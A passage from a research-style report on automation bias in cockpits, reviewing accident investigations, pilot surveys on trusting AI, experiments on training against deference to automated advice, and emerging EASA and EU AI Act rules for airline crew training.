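Knowing the outcome also makes the right action look more obvious than it was. Aviacionline's *Pilot error the main cause of the Sriwijaya Air crash* quotes the KNKT's conclusion that "the pilots had sufficient time to monitor the thrust lever asymmetry". Investigators knew that the thrust levers mattered, but the crew had to divide their attention among everything in the cockpit. Their monitoring can't be called complacent without knowing how often careful pilots check those levers in an ordinary climb.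 If most check no more often than this crew did, the problem lies more in normal practice than in the crew.

News reports can make cautious findings sound firmer. According to TimesLIVE, the KNKT said that complacency and confirmation bias may have been a factor in the poor monitoring, but AviationPros' *Faulty System Combined With Pilot Error Led To Boeing 737 Crash* says that the investigators' report "blames" both. The BEA wrote that the Air France pilot "likely attempted to track" the flight director bars. AIN's headline, *Final AF447 Report Suggests Pilot Slavishly Followed Flight Director Pitch-Up Commands* (2012), is much stronger, although the article itself uses "might" and "may". An instructor who based a lesson on the headlines would give a simpler account than the investigators did.

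Important recordings are also often missing. The cockpit voice recordings from the Emirates and Cairns flights had been overwritten. Investigators of the Sriwijaya crash had no recording of the captain's voice, which made it hard to analyse what happened in the cockpit, according to Reuters' *2021 Sriwijaya air crash*. Surviving pilots can describe what they did, but Mosier and colleagues found that pilots sometimes remember cues that were never there.

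Air France 447's recorders did not store the positions of the flight director's bars, so the BEA had to reconstruct them from other data. It recommended that regulators require aircraft to record them. The BEA could reconstruct the positions because a flight director computes its commands by fixed rules. Reconstructing a language model's advice may be impossible, because the model can give a different answer each time it is asked the same question. After an accident involving an assistant that uses a language model, investigators would need a record of the pilot's question, the data the assistant had and the answer it gave. Without that record, they might be unable to tell whether the crew had followed wrong advice or ignored good advice.

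The six cases also provide little evidence about how crews choose a diversion airport. Most of the pilots had well under a minute to respond, and the flight directors and collision-avoidance systems each gave one command at a time. A crew considering a diversion usually has several minutes, several acceptable options and people on the ground to ask. That should make wrong advice easier to reject, but a poor choice of airport may cause no damage and so never be investigated.

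## What pilots say about trusting AI

Pilots know of many conflicts and doubtful decisions that no investigator examines, so researchers also ask them directly. Their answers help researchers learn what confuses pilots and what their training left out, but are much less useful for predicting what a pilot will do when an aid gives wrong advice.

### How much trust pilots report

*The Technology Continuum on the Commercial Flight Deck* (Miller, Holley and colleagues, 2025) reports an online survey of 220 pilots, run from November 2024 to August 2025. About 41% were airline captains, 34% airline first officers and 12% flight instructors. About 40% had more than 10,000 flying hours. Pilots answered each question on a five-point scale from "strongly agree" to "strongly disagree". The table combines the two levels of agreement and the two levels of disagreement, and rounding makes some rows add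 up to 101%.

| Question | Agree | Neutral | Disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust AI to assist with pilot tasks | 52% | 29% | 19% |
| Confident that AI can make accurate and timely decisions | 35% | 39% | 27% |
| Confident that AI is safe and reliable | 33% | 39% | 29% |
| Would trust AI to prevent a mistake without the pilot's intervention | 25% | 39% | 36% |
| Would trust AI's decision as much as a human's | 17% | 36% | 47% |
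| Important to understand how AI makes decisions | 79% | 15% | 6% |
| Important to have training on the specific AI system | 83% | 13% | 5% |
| Important to be able to override AI and stay informed | 93% | 6% | 1% |

Some of the published percentages are misleading. Miller and colleagues report that 73% of pilots believe AI can make accurate and timely decisions, but that figure includes the 39% who gave a neutral answer. On the question about preventing a mistake, 39% were again neutral, but this time they count neutral answers as distrust and conclude that 75% of pilots do not trust AI to make decisions.

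This counting also makes pilots' views look inconsistent, because they seem to think highly of AI while trusting it only weakly. Without the neutral answers, 35% are confident in AI's decisions and 52% trust it to assist. Those figures are consistent, since a pilot can welcome help from a system without wanting it to decide.

It is harder to know what kind of AI the pilots had in mind when they answered. The survey's introduction gave the enhanced ground proximity warning system, which warns crews about terrain, as an example of simple AI. Pilots have used this system since the 1990s, and a pilot thinking of it would probably report more trust than one thinking of a chatbot. The 52% therefore does not show how many pilots would trust an AI that recommends a diversion airport. Miller and colleagues treat the figure as too low, but the questions did not specify how accurate the AI was.

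EASA's *Ethics for Artificial Intelligence in Aviation* found similarly lukewarm attitudes in a survey of aviation professionals in general. Their comfort with AI, trust in it and acceptance of it averaged 4.4 out of 7. Two-thirds rejected at least one of eight hypothetical uses. The average use was therefore rejected by between 8% of respondents, if each of those people rejected only one, and 67%, if they rejected all eight.

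### Which source pilots act on

*An Examination of Pilot-Reported Trust and Response to Information Conflicts* reports an online questionnaire of 108 airline, corporate and general aviation pilots about conflicts they had experienced themselves. These involved ordinary cockpit information, not AI. Conflicts about weather were the most common, and typically arose between a certified display in the instrument panel and an uncertified app on an electronic flight bag, the tablet on which pilots keep charts and other flight information.

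Most pilots trusted the certified system because they considered it accurate, reliable and up to date, and because they knew about the source. Most also acted on it, partly because they trusted it, but also because they had been trained to use it, the rules called for it, and it indicated the more hazardous situation. An airline that installs a certified AI adviser and trains its crews to use it will give them similar reasons to follow its advice, even if they privately doubt it.

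Danger mattered more than trust in the interviews that preceded the questionnaire. Carroll, Wilt and colleagues (2019), in *Examining Pilot Decision Making in Information-Rich Cockpits*, spoke to seven airline, three corporate and three general aviation pilots. When explaining why they had acted on a source, pilots said 16 times that it showed the more hazardous situation and 8 times that they trusted it most. (Pilots could describe several conflicts, which is presumably why one count exceeds 13.)

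Acting on the more alarming source is usually prudent in bad weather, because an unnecessary detour does far less harm than flying into a storm. But a pilot who does this may be following the source they trust less. It also leads to a commission error when the more alarming source is wrong, as with a false engine-fire warning. And it helps little in choosing between two airports when one has a wet runway and the other may be full.

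Familiarity is linked to both higher and lower trust. In *Factors Influencing Pilot Trust in Electronic Flight Bag Information*, Pittorie, Rebensky and colleagues (2021) found that pilots with more flight hours or more experience with the specific app trusted the information more, but those who used an electronic flight bag more often trusted it less. Frequent users may have seen more errors, although a correlation cannot confirm that.

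Carroll tested Boeing 737 pilots in a simulator and found that the more closely uncertified information was integrated into the instrument panel, the more likely pilots were to notice and investigate conflicts with approved sources. One might expect the reverse, because the panel makes the information look official.

### No time to assess the aid in an emergency

In *Resilience Through Appropriation* (2023), Zhang, Storath and colleagues interviewed eight pilots with an average of about 10,300 flying hours and showed them two mock-ups of a diversion aid. One ranked airports by criteria the pilot had set, and the other only highlighted possible problems. Five pilots named over-reliance as a risk. Six said they would use such an aid critically, for example by double-checking it, and five said they would make their own decision before consulting it.

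The interviewers then asked what the pilots would do if the aid did not take an important factor into account, such as a no-fly zone that made the best-looking airport unavailable. The pilots were sceptical of using such an aid and did not want to work out whether it was right while making the decision. One said, "Then it occupies me more than making the decision myself." Seven of the eight said they would need to be able to rely on the aid before using it.

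The pilots would not trust the aid blindly, but they also refused to spend time in an emergency deciding how far to trust it. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to pilots wanting to fit the aid into their own decision-making rather than supervise it. For example, pilots already check whether a runway is open as part of any diversion, but checking whether the aid's advice accounts for the closure notice is extra work.

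Deciding whether to trust a recommendation can easily cancel the time an aid saves. Suppose a crew needs four minutes to choose an airport unaided. If they spend one minute reading the aid's recommendation and four more deciding whether to believe it, they have lost a minute. But the aid is just as incomplete if they don't check it, so pilots need to learn what it leaves out before an emergency happens.

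Pilots are unlikely to learn how reliable an aid is from real diversions. One of the eight pilots recalled only four or five in twelve years. An aid that gave wrong advice in one diversion out of ten would have a 59% chance of being right in all five. Four pilots expected extensive training on such a system, and four said that using it during normal flight would help them get to know it.

*Pilot Attitudes Toward AI in the Cockpit*, by Zhang, Liu and Hußmann, reports earlier interviews with three test pilots and a former airline pilot, who also wondered how they would judge an AI. One pointed out that a captain can talk to a young co-pilot to set expectations, and asked of AI, "How does it tell how good it is?" All four worried more about whether AI could cope with complex situations than about whether it was trustworthy in general. An assistant that misunderstood the situation could add to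 their workload when they were busiest.

### Divided opinions on recommendations

Zhang and colleagues report that, after using the assistant in the Hamburg diversion experiment, 30 of the 32 pilots said its greatest benefit was a quick overview of the relevant information. The pilots were much more divided about recommendations. Seventeen found them helpful or wanted them added to their version of the assistant, while 11 rejected them or found them unhelpful.

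Pilots who objected felt that recommendations took the decision away from them. One described how easily this could happen: "ah okay, if it says so, then we'll take Hanover". IFALPA, the international federation of pilots' associations, similarly demands that AI support pilots, not replace them. Other pilots saw no threat to their authority, because questioning the system is part of their job. Two pilots warned that having to double-check recommendations could slow them down.

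Some pilots suggested that the assistant should show its recommendation only after they had decided for themselves. A captain with 13,000 flying hours compared this to crew resource management, the training and procedures that crews use to communicate and cross-check each other. If the captain names a favourite airport and asks whether the first officer minds, the first officer will simply agree, so the captain keeps quiet at first: "Let the other one say it so that there is redundancy".

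An AI recommendation can do harm even when pilots are free to reject it, for the same reason that a captain's opinion can when the captain speaks first. The first officer is free to disagree, but after hearing the captain's choice may never form a separate view. A first officer may find an AI aid easier to contradict than a captain because it has no rank. But a recommendation on a shared screen can influence both pilots before either speaks, while a captain who speaks first influences only the first officer.

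### Why stated trust is a weak guide to behaviour

In the same experiment, every pilot accepted the coloured hints, and one called them "less patronizing" than recommendations. But half the pilots who had only hints chose Hanover without considering the traffic, so accepting the hints did not mean that pilots would notice what was missing.

Distrust does not reliably protect people either. The students in Skitka's study followed most of an aid's wrong directives even though they thought it less reliable than it was. Whether people act on their general opinion of an aid also depends on what else is happening when they decide. A pilot may intend to check every recommendation, and do so on quiet flights, but fail to check one that arrives during a radio call.

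Pilots' answers also depend on how specifically researchers ask. When Carroll and colleagues first asked the 13 pilots whether they had experienced conflicting information, nine said yes. When they later asked about weather, traffic and navigation specifically, all 13 described a conflict. The four who had not said yes at first had probably come to see such conflicts as a normal part of flying. Researchers who ask only whether pilots have "problems with automation" will miss the problems pilots have grown used to.

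The four pilots in the earlier interviews also said they had no difficulty monitoring today's automation, and some were irritated by the question. People cannot report missing something they did not notice, and Zhang and colleagues advise caution about the pilots' answer because so much research has found complacency.

To find out whether pilots' trust in an aid matches its reliability, researchers would have to ask each pilot how far they trust it in particular situations, then record what the same pilot does when the aid is right and when it is wrong. The pilots' answers alone would not be enough, even if they were accurate. Comparing one group's opinions with another group's behaviour cannot show whether the pilots who say they are careful are the ones who catch the errors.

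### What pilots find opaque and what their training lacked

Pilots' accounts are more reliable about what they do not understand. In the diversion experiment, 17 of the 32 pilots wondered exactly what the assistant took into account. They asked whether the flying time included the approach, whether the stopping margin allowed for a technical failure, and whether the fuel on arrival included the final reserve. The last question matters because if the display shows 40 minutes of fuel and this includes a 30-minute reserve, the crew has only 10 minutes to spare.

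Far fewer pilots asked how the assistant worked. Three asked why it had recommended an airport, four asked how it weighted the criteria, and four asked why it had highlighted something. In the larger survey, 79% of respondents considered it important to understand how AI makes decisions. Judging by these questions, many of them may want a clear list of what the system includes and leaves out more than an explanation of its algorithm.

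Bender and Hayden (2025) interviewed only seven pilots in training and four instructors for *Investigating Young Pilots' Perception, Training, and Reliance on Automation*. All were men aged 19 to 27, and most were students or recent graduates of an aviation university. The trainees called their automation training balanced and felt ready to fly by hand when necessary. But when asked what was ineffective, they mentioned inconsistent teaching, too little useful detail and a lack of formal training. They wanted dedicated lessons and more practice in the simulator or in flight.

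The instructors' answers help explain the inconsistency. They gave differing figures, roughly 5 to 10 hours, for the time they spent on automation in the instrument course, and they largely left students to learn it themselves. They complained that students relied on automation too much and thought they could "sit back and relax". The trainees felt overwhelmed when they had to program the system while talking to air traffic control.

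Six of the seven trainees said they would disconnect the automation and fly by hand if they had difficulty with it, though the paper's discussion section wrongly describes this as unanimous. This is a sound response to an autopilot problem, but it does not help with a wrong recommendation. A pilot who accepts a poor diversion airport may not notice any difficulty, and flying there by hand would not correct the choice.

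Instructors also seem to see over-reliance mainly as a threat to flying skills. In later interviews for *Exploring Generation Z*, Bender found that nine of ten instructors stressed how relying too much on the autopilot affects students' manual flying. More practice at the controls addresses that problem but does not teach students to question a recommendation.

Training also neglects the conflicts that pilots report most often. *Recommended Training Practices to Prepare Pilots to Cope With Information Conflicts* (Carroll, Sanchez and Wilt, 2021) reports that pilots get little training in interpreting differences between weather sources, partly because training devices do not simulate cockpit weather information realistically. Most simulators also have no built-in way to make two systems disagree. A pilot can therefore complete a course without having to decide which of two weather displays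 to believe.

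## Trials of training, crew checking and deciding first

Researchers have tried to reduce deference by warning people about it, adding a second person, letting trainees see the aid fail, holding people accountable, and making them decide before they see the advice. Training should lead people to reject more wrong advice without rejecting more right advice. Most of the trials counted only the errors people made when the aid was wrong, so a trainee who ignored the aid altogether would have counted as a success.

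### Teaching people about automation bias

Skitka's follow-up experiment with 144 students tested three kinds of instruction. The students did the same simulated flight task as in the first experiment, with the same warning that the aid could be wrong, but flew four flights instead of eight. One group was told they could check the aid's directives, and another was told they must. A third group was also told they must check, but first learned that people tend to rely too much on such aids, what omission and commission errors are, and how to prevent them.

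| Instruction | Wrong directives followed, out of six | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| You can check the aid | 3.84 | 1.61 |
| You must check the aid | 3.31 | 2.12 |
| You must check the aid, with an explanation of automation bias | 2.59 | 1.72 |

The explanation reduced commission errors by about a third compared with the ordinary instruction. But the students who received it still followed 43% of the wrong directives, minutes after learning about this mistake.

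Skitka reports that the explanation worked better than both other instructions, but the published figures clearly support only one of these comparisons. If the groups were of equal size, students who heard the explanation followed between 0.4 and 2.1 fewer wrong directives than those told they could check (a 95% confidence interval). Compared with students told they must check, the interval runs from 1.7 fewer to 0.2 more. The reported test statistic (F = 12.80) also looks like an error, because the averages and standard deviations imply a value of about 3.8. The whole package probably helped, but the experiment doesn't establish how much the explanation added to a firm instruction to check, or show that the firm instruction was useless.

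Half the participants also saw "Verify" with every directive, but this made no significant difference. The word appeared whether the directive was right or wrong, so it didn't show which ones needed checking. Students who obeyed it would mostly have found nothing wrong, and could easily have learned to ignore it.

None of these measures significantly reduced omission errors, which averaged 1.85 out of six, although the explanation covered them too. One possible reason is that a directive from the aid reminds people of the lesson, but nothing reminds them when the aid misses an event. If so, pilots need a habit of scanning the instruments at regular times to catch missed events, and a warning about bias won't create that habit.

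Two gaps in the experiment matter to an airline. Skitka does not report whether the students who heard the explanation also ignored more of the correct directives. The flights also came soon after the instruction, so the experiment can't show whether the benefit would have lasted a week. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick published the same experiment in a journal as *Automation bias and errors* (2000), so that paper should not count as a second trial in favour of the training.

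The result did not carry over to professional crews. Mosier, Skitka, Dunbar and McDonnell (2001), in *Aircrews and Automation Bias*, tested professional pilots in a cockpit simulator and found no effect from either training about automation bias or prompts to verify. The study could have missed a modest benefit, because simulator studies rarely include many crews. But its participants and task were much closer to an airline's than the students and their task were, so its result should carry more weight in planning a course.

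Pilots may gain less than students because they already know what the training teaches. The pilots who shut down a healthy engine in response to the false fire warning could state the rule that such a lecture would have taught.

### Adding a second person

Airlines count on the second pilot to catch the first pilot's mistakes. Sumwalt, Thomas and Dismukes (2002), in *Enhancing Flight-crew Monitoring Skills Can Increase Flight Safety*, describe monitoring and cross-checking within a crew as potentially the last line of defence. Whether this catches a machine's error depends on how independently the two pilots check.

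In Skitka's follow-up, 48 students worked alone and 96 worked in pairs. In each pair, one student acted as pilot, kept the target centred and pressed all the buttons. The other acted as co-pilot, helped watch for events and worked through 75 multiplication problems, which stood in for a co-pilot's other duties. The experimenters told both students that they were responsible for monitoring.

Pairs and individuals did not differ significantly in either kind of error. Skitka does not give their averages separately, but if pair members had checked independently, a pair would have followed a wrong directive only when both members would have followed it alone. Given the overall average of 3.25, individuals would then have followed about 3.9 of the six wrong directives and pairs about 2.6. For missed events, the figures would have been about 2.6 and 1.1. With 48 individuals and 48 pairs, the experiment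 would very probably have detected differences that large.

People often perform a familiar task better in front of others, which suggested that a partner would make both students more vigilant. But Skitka also cites an experiment in which people watching a screen for brief flashes made more than twice as many errors in groups of three as they did alone. The students' results could reflect this kind of loafing, or they could equally reflect the multiplication problems, which gave the co-pilot a good reason to look away.

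Two pilots can also fail together when neither is loafing. Suppose each pilot checks half of an aid's recommendations. If they choose at random, 25% will go unchecked. But if both check when the flight is quiet and neither checks when it is busy, 50% will go unchecked, the same as with one pilot. Their errors are also linked when both read the same recommendation on the same screen, or when both consult the weather report that caused the aid's error.

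The student pairs differed from airline crews in ways that could make the result too pessimistic. They had never worked together and had no standard calls for challenging each other, and the co-pilot could stop a wrong response only by speaking up before the pilot pressed the button. However, Mosier and colleagues found that automation bias persisted in the professional crews. Skitka notes that this study had no pilots working alone for comparison. It therefore could not directly measure how many errors a second pilot prevented.

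### Experiencing an aid's failures

Researchers in Berlin tested how experiencing an aid's failure differs from only being told that it can fail. They used the simulated spacecraft life-support system, in which an aid sounds an alarm when it detects a fault, diagnoses it and recommends a repair. The researchers told every participant that the aid could fail and that its diagnoses needed checking, so the experiments show what experiencing a failure adds to a warning, but not what the warning itself achieved.

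#### Alarms that failed to sound

Bahner and colleagues analysed the results of 23 engineering students, who each dealt with ten faults during an hour of training with the aid. For about half the students, the aid failed to detect two of the faults. These students recorded the faults they noticed and the experimenter gave them feedback, so they knew what the aid had missed. For the rest, the aid detected all ten faults.

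In the 100-minute test that followed, the aid handled nine faults correctly and then failed to detect the tenth. Eight of 10 students who had only heard about failures overlooked it, compared with 2 of 11 who had experienced them. When the aid missed another fault shortly afterwards, the figures were 2 of 9 and 2 of 11. (The researchers had no usable result for a few students on each fault.)

Students who had only heard about failures seem to have learned from the first missed fault what the others had learned in training. The training's benefit was that students learned this earlier. That matters a great deal in aviation, where the first fault an aid misses in flight may be so serious that the crew has no chance to apply the lesson later.

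The students who had experienced missed faults also monitored the system more closely while the aid reported nothing wrong, opening about 19 readings a minute compared with 14 for the others. Closer monitoring was clearly worthwhile in this experiment, but it takes attention, which in a cockpit has to come from another task.

At the end of the test, the aid detected a fault but diagnosed it wrongly. About 74% of the students followed the wrong diagnosis, with nearly equal proportions in the two groups. Both groups had also been equally lax in checking the earlier, correct diagnoses, opening on average 60% of the relevant readings. Experiencing silent alarms had not made the students more suspicious of the aid's diagnoses when it did sound an alarm. The experiment had so few students that it could have missed a moderate effect on errors, but the checking records show no sign of one.

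On the first nine faults, students who later caught the wrong diagnosis had opened 89% of the relevant readings, compared with 49% for those who followed it. An instructor could have identified many of the vulnerable students while the aid was still right. The share of relevant readings a pilot opens would be a useful measure for crew training, because it doesn't depend on how the pilot responds to a single trick recommendation.

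#### Wrong diagnoses

Bahner and colleagues also describe an earlier experiment with the reverse failure, in which trainees received wrong diagnoses from an aid whose alarms always worked. These trainees later checked the aid's diagnoses more thoroughly than trainees who had only heard about failures, but they did not monitor the system more closely when the aid gave no alarm. In both experiments, people became more careful only about the function that had failed. Bahner and colleagues conclude that training should include failures of each function.

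The same specificity makes training with AI advisers difficult. An instructor can demonstrate a missed alarm and a wrong diagnosis in an afternoon, but nobody can list in advance every error a language model might make, such as inventing a runway, misreading a fuel table or applying a rule from the wrong aircraft. Nobody has established whether pilots who experience a few of these errors become more careful about the others.

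In *Misuse of automation*, Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey tested whether a single wrong diagnosis from an aid makes people less likely to follow a later wrong one. Their 88 engineering students first learned to diagnose faults without the aid and had to pass a test to continue. Half received a wrong diagnosis at the start of the main session. The aid then gave either five or 20 correct diagnoses before a final wrong one. Manzey and colleagues also described this experiment in 2012, as the second of their two life-support experiments, so the two papers do not provide independent evidence.

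| Correct diagnoses before the final wrong one | Followed it without an earlier failure | Followed it after an earlier failure |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 6 of 22 | 0 of 22 |
| 20 | 3 of 22 | 2 of 22 |
| Total | 9 of 44 | 2 of 44 |

Overall, 20% of the students without an earlier failure followed the final wrong diagnosis, compared with 5% of those who had experienced one. A difference at least this large would arise by chance about one time in 20.

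The table also gives reason to doubt that the protection lasts. Nearly all the difference comes from the students who experienced the second failure within about half an hour of the first. Among those who worked with the aid for two hours, the earlier failure made almost no difference to errors. The numbers are too small to establish whether the protection wore off or lasted.

The change in checking lasted longer. Over the whole two hours, students who had experienced a failure opened 97% of the readings needed to verify each diagnosis, compared with 92% for the others, and did not take significantly longer to decide. Their trust in the aid fell sharply after the first failure and recovered slowly as the aid gave correct diagnoses, but stayed below that of students who had seen no failure. An airline should want its pilots to respond this way, by continuing to use the aid and checking it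 a little more thoroughly without taking much longer. But two hours is very short compared with the six months or more that may pass between a pilot's simulator sessions.

As in the first experiment, some students looked at the right pages without taking in what they saw. This seems to have happened to four of the 11 who followed the final wrong diagnosis. They would have passed training that rewards pilots for opening the right pages, unless they were also asked what the pages showed.

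Students who had not seen an earlier wrong diagnosis followed the final diagnosis far less often in this experiment (20%) than in the experiment with silent alarms (74%). The qualifying test may partly explain this, because a person who can diagnose a fault unaided knows what the readings should look like and can recognise a mismatch. The experiments also differed in other ways, including how much the aid did for the user, so this is only a possibility. But it suggests that practising decisions without an aid may protect people from the aid's mistakes more than learning about bias does.

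Neither experiment measured how often students rejected correct diagnoses, which could happen if failures in training are too dramatic or too frequent. A bad experience can also lead people to stop using an aid altogether, as most pilots did with the language model after a failed first scenario in the simulated take-offs from Telluride. A fair trial would count both wrong recommendations accepted and correct ones rejected, and would retest people after a few months.

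### Training in monitoring

In the NASA study *The Effects of Training and Flight Director Use on Pilot Monitoring Performance* (2021), Billman, Mumaw and colleagues taught monitoring as a skill, without focusing on errors in an aid's advice. They gave one hour of training to 19 first officers from a major US airline, who flew in a simulator before and after it. Most were fairly new to the airline, but they had a median of 7,000 flying hours.

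The training treated monitoring as a cycle of three steps:

1. Decide what most needs updating in your understanding of the flight.
2. Look for the evidence that would update it.
3. Decide whether anything needs to be done.

The researchers planted problems in each flight, such as a change to an inappropriate autopilot mode, and decided in advance which pilot actions or aircraft states would show that the pilot had noticed. This meant they did not have to rely on pilots' memories of what they had checked, which had proved unreliable in the false engine-fire experiment.

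Monitoring improved modestly but significantly after the training, but every pilot received it, so some of the improvement may have come from flying a second session in the same simulator. The researchers limited this risk by using matched pairs of problems and varying their order. To measure the training's own effect, they would have needed a group that flew both sessions without it.

The problems also concerned the aircraft's flight path, not recommendations about where to go. The training might help a crew notice uneven engine thrust or a flight director commanding a turn the wrong way, but it is less clear that it would help them notice what is missing from a list of recommended airports. The first step of the cycle could help with this if pilots learn to ask what they don't yet know about an airport before they look at the aid's reasons for recommending it, though nobody has tested that.

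### Holding people to account

Mosier and colleagues found that holding airline pilots to account made no significant difference to their errors in the simulator. This is discouraging for the idea that people check a decision more carefully when they expect to justify it.

In *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found that students made accountable for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions showed less automation bias than the other students.

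The two results are compatible if accountability helps mainly people who have little of it to begin with. Students taking part for course credit normally don't have to justify their decisions to anyone, while airline pilots in a simulator already expect others to judge theirs, so an experimenter's extra demand may add very little. The difference could also be due to chance or to the tasks. Either way, the student result gives an airline little reason to expect that another form or signature will improve checking.

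What pilots are held accountable for also affects how they treat a machine's advice. Accountability for accuracy penalises them for rejecting right advice as well as for accepting wrong advice, so it gives them no incentive to distrust everything. Pilots who have to explain only the machine errors they let through could avoid blame by ignoring the machine. Having to explain every departure from its advice could instead encourage them to follow it, and airlines that log whether crews accepted a recommendation could create this incentive unintentionally.

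### Deciding first and enforced delay

Other researchers have changed when people see the advice. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) compared three such procedures in an online experiment with 199 people, who chose ingredient swaps to reduce the carbohydrates in a meal. In one version, participants decided first and could revise their answer after seeing the AI's recommendation. In another, they had to wait for the recommendation, and in the third, they saw it only if they asked.

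Taken together, these procedures reduced over-reliance compared with showing an explained recommendation straight away. But people gave the least favourable ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance most. On average, people who enjoy effortful thinking also benefited more than others. An airline that chose a procedure because pilots liked it in a trial might therefore get the least effective version, and the pilots who most needed help might benefit least.

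Reducing over-reliance helps only if people still accept good advice, and an experiment with 19 veterinary radiologists suggests that deciding first may make them less likely to do so. In *Who Goes First?*, Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022) asked some of the radiologists to record provisional findings from an X-ray image before they saw the AI's. Those who decided first were less likely to agree with the AI, whether it was right or wrong. They also found its advice less useful, and when they disagreed with it they were less likely to ask for a colleague's opinion.

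The last result is worrying for crews. The main advantage of deciding first is that a pilot who has named an airport and then sees a different recommendation has a reason to check both. Pilots lose that advantage if committing to an answer makes them less willing to consult anyone. At Überlingen, too, an early commitment probably made it easier for the Tupolev's crew to reject a correct command.

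How pilots respond to disagreement with an aid matters a great deal because disagreement can be frequent even when both are usually right. If a pilot choosing between two airports is right 80% of the time, the aid is right 90% of the time, and their errors are independent, they will disagree in 26 cases out of 100.

| Response to disagreement | Correct final choices out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Always keep the first answer | 80 |
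| Always accept the aid's answer | 90 |
| Check, and settle nine in ten disagreements correctly | 95 |

Deciding first does not by itself improve accuracy. A pilot who then sticks to the first answer does worse than one who follows the aid. Deciding first is useful because it shows the pilot the 26 cases where the two disagree, which most need checking, so the pilot can leave the other 74 alone. In two of those 74, the pilot and the aid will both be wrong, and no disagreement will prompt a check. There will be more such cases if both used the same outdated weather report.

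Deciding first may add less time than expected. The radiologists who did so took no longer over their cases, perhaps because they would have had to examine the image anyway. A fixed delay before the recommendation appears is harder to justify in an aircraft, because the crew may need the recommendation urgently and waiting does not ensure that they think about the right thing. Deciding first is impossible with a flight director and would be dangerous with a collision-avoidance command, but it suits a diversion when there are several minutes to spare.

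Neither experiment tested pilots. The airline captain who wanted the first officer to speak before hearing the captain's choice was applying the same procedure to two people. Pilots may therefore find deciding first more natural than the online participants did. They might still abandon it on a busy flight, and a one-session trial would not reveal that.

### AI-literacy training since 2025

Courses on AI now often teach people to evaluate its answers critically, but a 2025 medical trial shows that people can complete a substantial course and still be vulnerable to wrong AI advice. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues recruited 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of AI-literacy training on what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to judge the answers.

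Each doctor diagnosed six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT. For half the doctors, the researchers put deliberate errors into the recommendations for three of the cases. These doctors averaged 73%, compared with 85% for the other doctors. After adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points. If the errors affected only the three cases that contained them, scores on those cases were about 28 points lower.

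Some of this loss may reflect the help the comparison group got from good advice, rather than doctors giving up a correct judgement. A group with no advice would have separated the two effects. The trial also cannot show whether the course helped, because every doctor had taken it. But even after 20 hours of instruction, including critical evaluation, doctors who received flawed advice did much worse than those who received sound advice.

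The comparison of West Point cadets with the public doesn't settle the question either, because the two groups differed in much more than what they had been taught about AI. Neither study randomly assigned people to receive the training or go without it, and an airline needs that comparison before buying a course.

There is no better evidence from aviation in these years, because a trial must include deliberately wrong AI advice to test whether training helps pilots reject it. Course results can still show that participants know more about AI or feel more confident using it, but such results would not have distinguished the doctors who were misled from those who were not.

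Changes in reported trust are not a reliable measure of success either. *Trust and Calibration in AI-Mediated Decision Support Under Conditions of Risk* (Fike, Wang and Bashir, 2026) reviewed six studies of people using AI advice, only one of which deliberately exposed participants to AI errors. In that study, trust fell modestly and reliance on the AI fell even less. In the life-support experiment, by contrast, a single wrong diagnosis reduced trust and increased checking. Those students had independent readings and had learned how to interpret them, which may explain why they checked more when their trust fell. A person who trusts an aid less but has no practical way to check it can only follow the advice or ignore it.

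## Designing and assessing crew training

A warning about automation bias made no measurable difference to professional pilots, so a course has to give crews a practical way to find out when a recommendation is wrong. The European rules that may require training with AI advisers are unfinished, so an airline that wants to start now has to design its own exercise and decide what would count as success.

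### Rules and proposals in late 2026

EASA proposed its first AI rules in November 2025 and presents them as a general framework that could later extend to other areas of aviation. Public comments closed in March 2026, and Ryan reported that EASA had still not responded to them in September. A second proposal will apply the framework to particular areas. EASA's plan for this work, *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, lists the EU regulations on air operations and aircrew among those the agency intends to amend. Pilot training is therefore within its scope, but airlines have no final text to follow.

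The rules build on a 2024 EASA concept paper, which gives the best idea of what they might contain. It gives an assistant that suggests the best diversion as an example of Level 1B AI, meaning AI that helps a person decide. Airlines using such an assistant would have to adapt their training and ensure that pilots' licences take account of AI. Designers would have to assess the risk that pilots might lose skills, counter it with training, and provide a way to record what the system and its user did.

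An airline would still have to work out most of the training itself. The suggested topics include basic AI concepts, human factors and ethics, but not practice with wrong advice. Most of the new human-factors guidance is for Level 2, where the AI carries out decisions or actions under human oversight. EASA expects commission errors to become more likely at that level, and it may be right, but the Hamburg assistant misled pilots even though it only gave recommendations.

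The 2024 paper also covers only machine learning, so it would not apply to an aid that scores airports by a hand-written formula, as the Hamburg assistant did. In June, EASA (2026) proposed a new edition that extends to symbolic AI, which typically reasons from explicit rules. EASA (2026) has since told aviation authorities in Asia and the Pacific that "simply placing a human 'in the loop' is not enough". It suggested asking whether the expected human role is realistic in normal and abnormal operations. A simulator session that includes wrong advice can test this directly.

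#### How far the EU AI Act reaches

The EU's AI Act explicitly mentions automation bias. Article 14 requires human oversight of high-risk systems, and providers must enable overseers to be aware of their tendency to over-rely on AI, as *Automation Bias in the AI Act* explains.

The article applies to civil aviation only indirectly. According to *Development of a Holistic Assessment Framework for the Design of AI-Based Automation* (Stroeve, Kirwan and Everdij, 2026), the Act amended EU aviation law so that rules on airworthiness, air traffic management and unmanned aircraft must take the high-risk requirements into account. The amendments do not cover pilot licensing or airline operations. The Act can therefore influence how a manufacturer designs a diversion aid, but a duty to train pilots would have to come from EASA's wider plan to amend the aircrew and operations rules.

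Awareness is also a low standard, since pilots can know a rule and still break it, as they did with the false fire warning.

#### The FAA and competency frameworks

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) published a roadmap for AI safety assurance in 2024. It deals mainly with how to show that AI systems are safe, and in it the FAA cautions against treating AI as a person. *Interpersonal trust, institutional trust and trust in technology in Air Traffic Control* (2026) cites 2025 human-factors guidance for AI in the FAA's own systems. Neither the roadmap nor the guidance is a syllabus for pilots who use an AI adviser.

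Airlines can add such training to programmes they already run. Many use competency frameworks, in which instructors grade pilots on broad abilities such as decision-making, situation awareness, communication and workload management. Evidence-based training builds regular simulator sessions around these competencies. None of the competencies is specific to machine advice, so a crew could earn a good grade for decision-making in a session where every machine recommendation was right.

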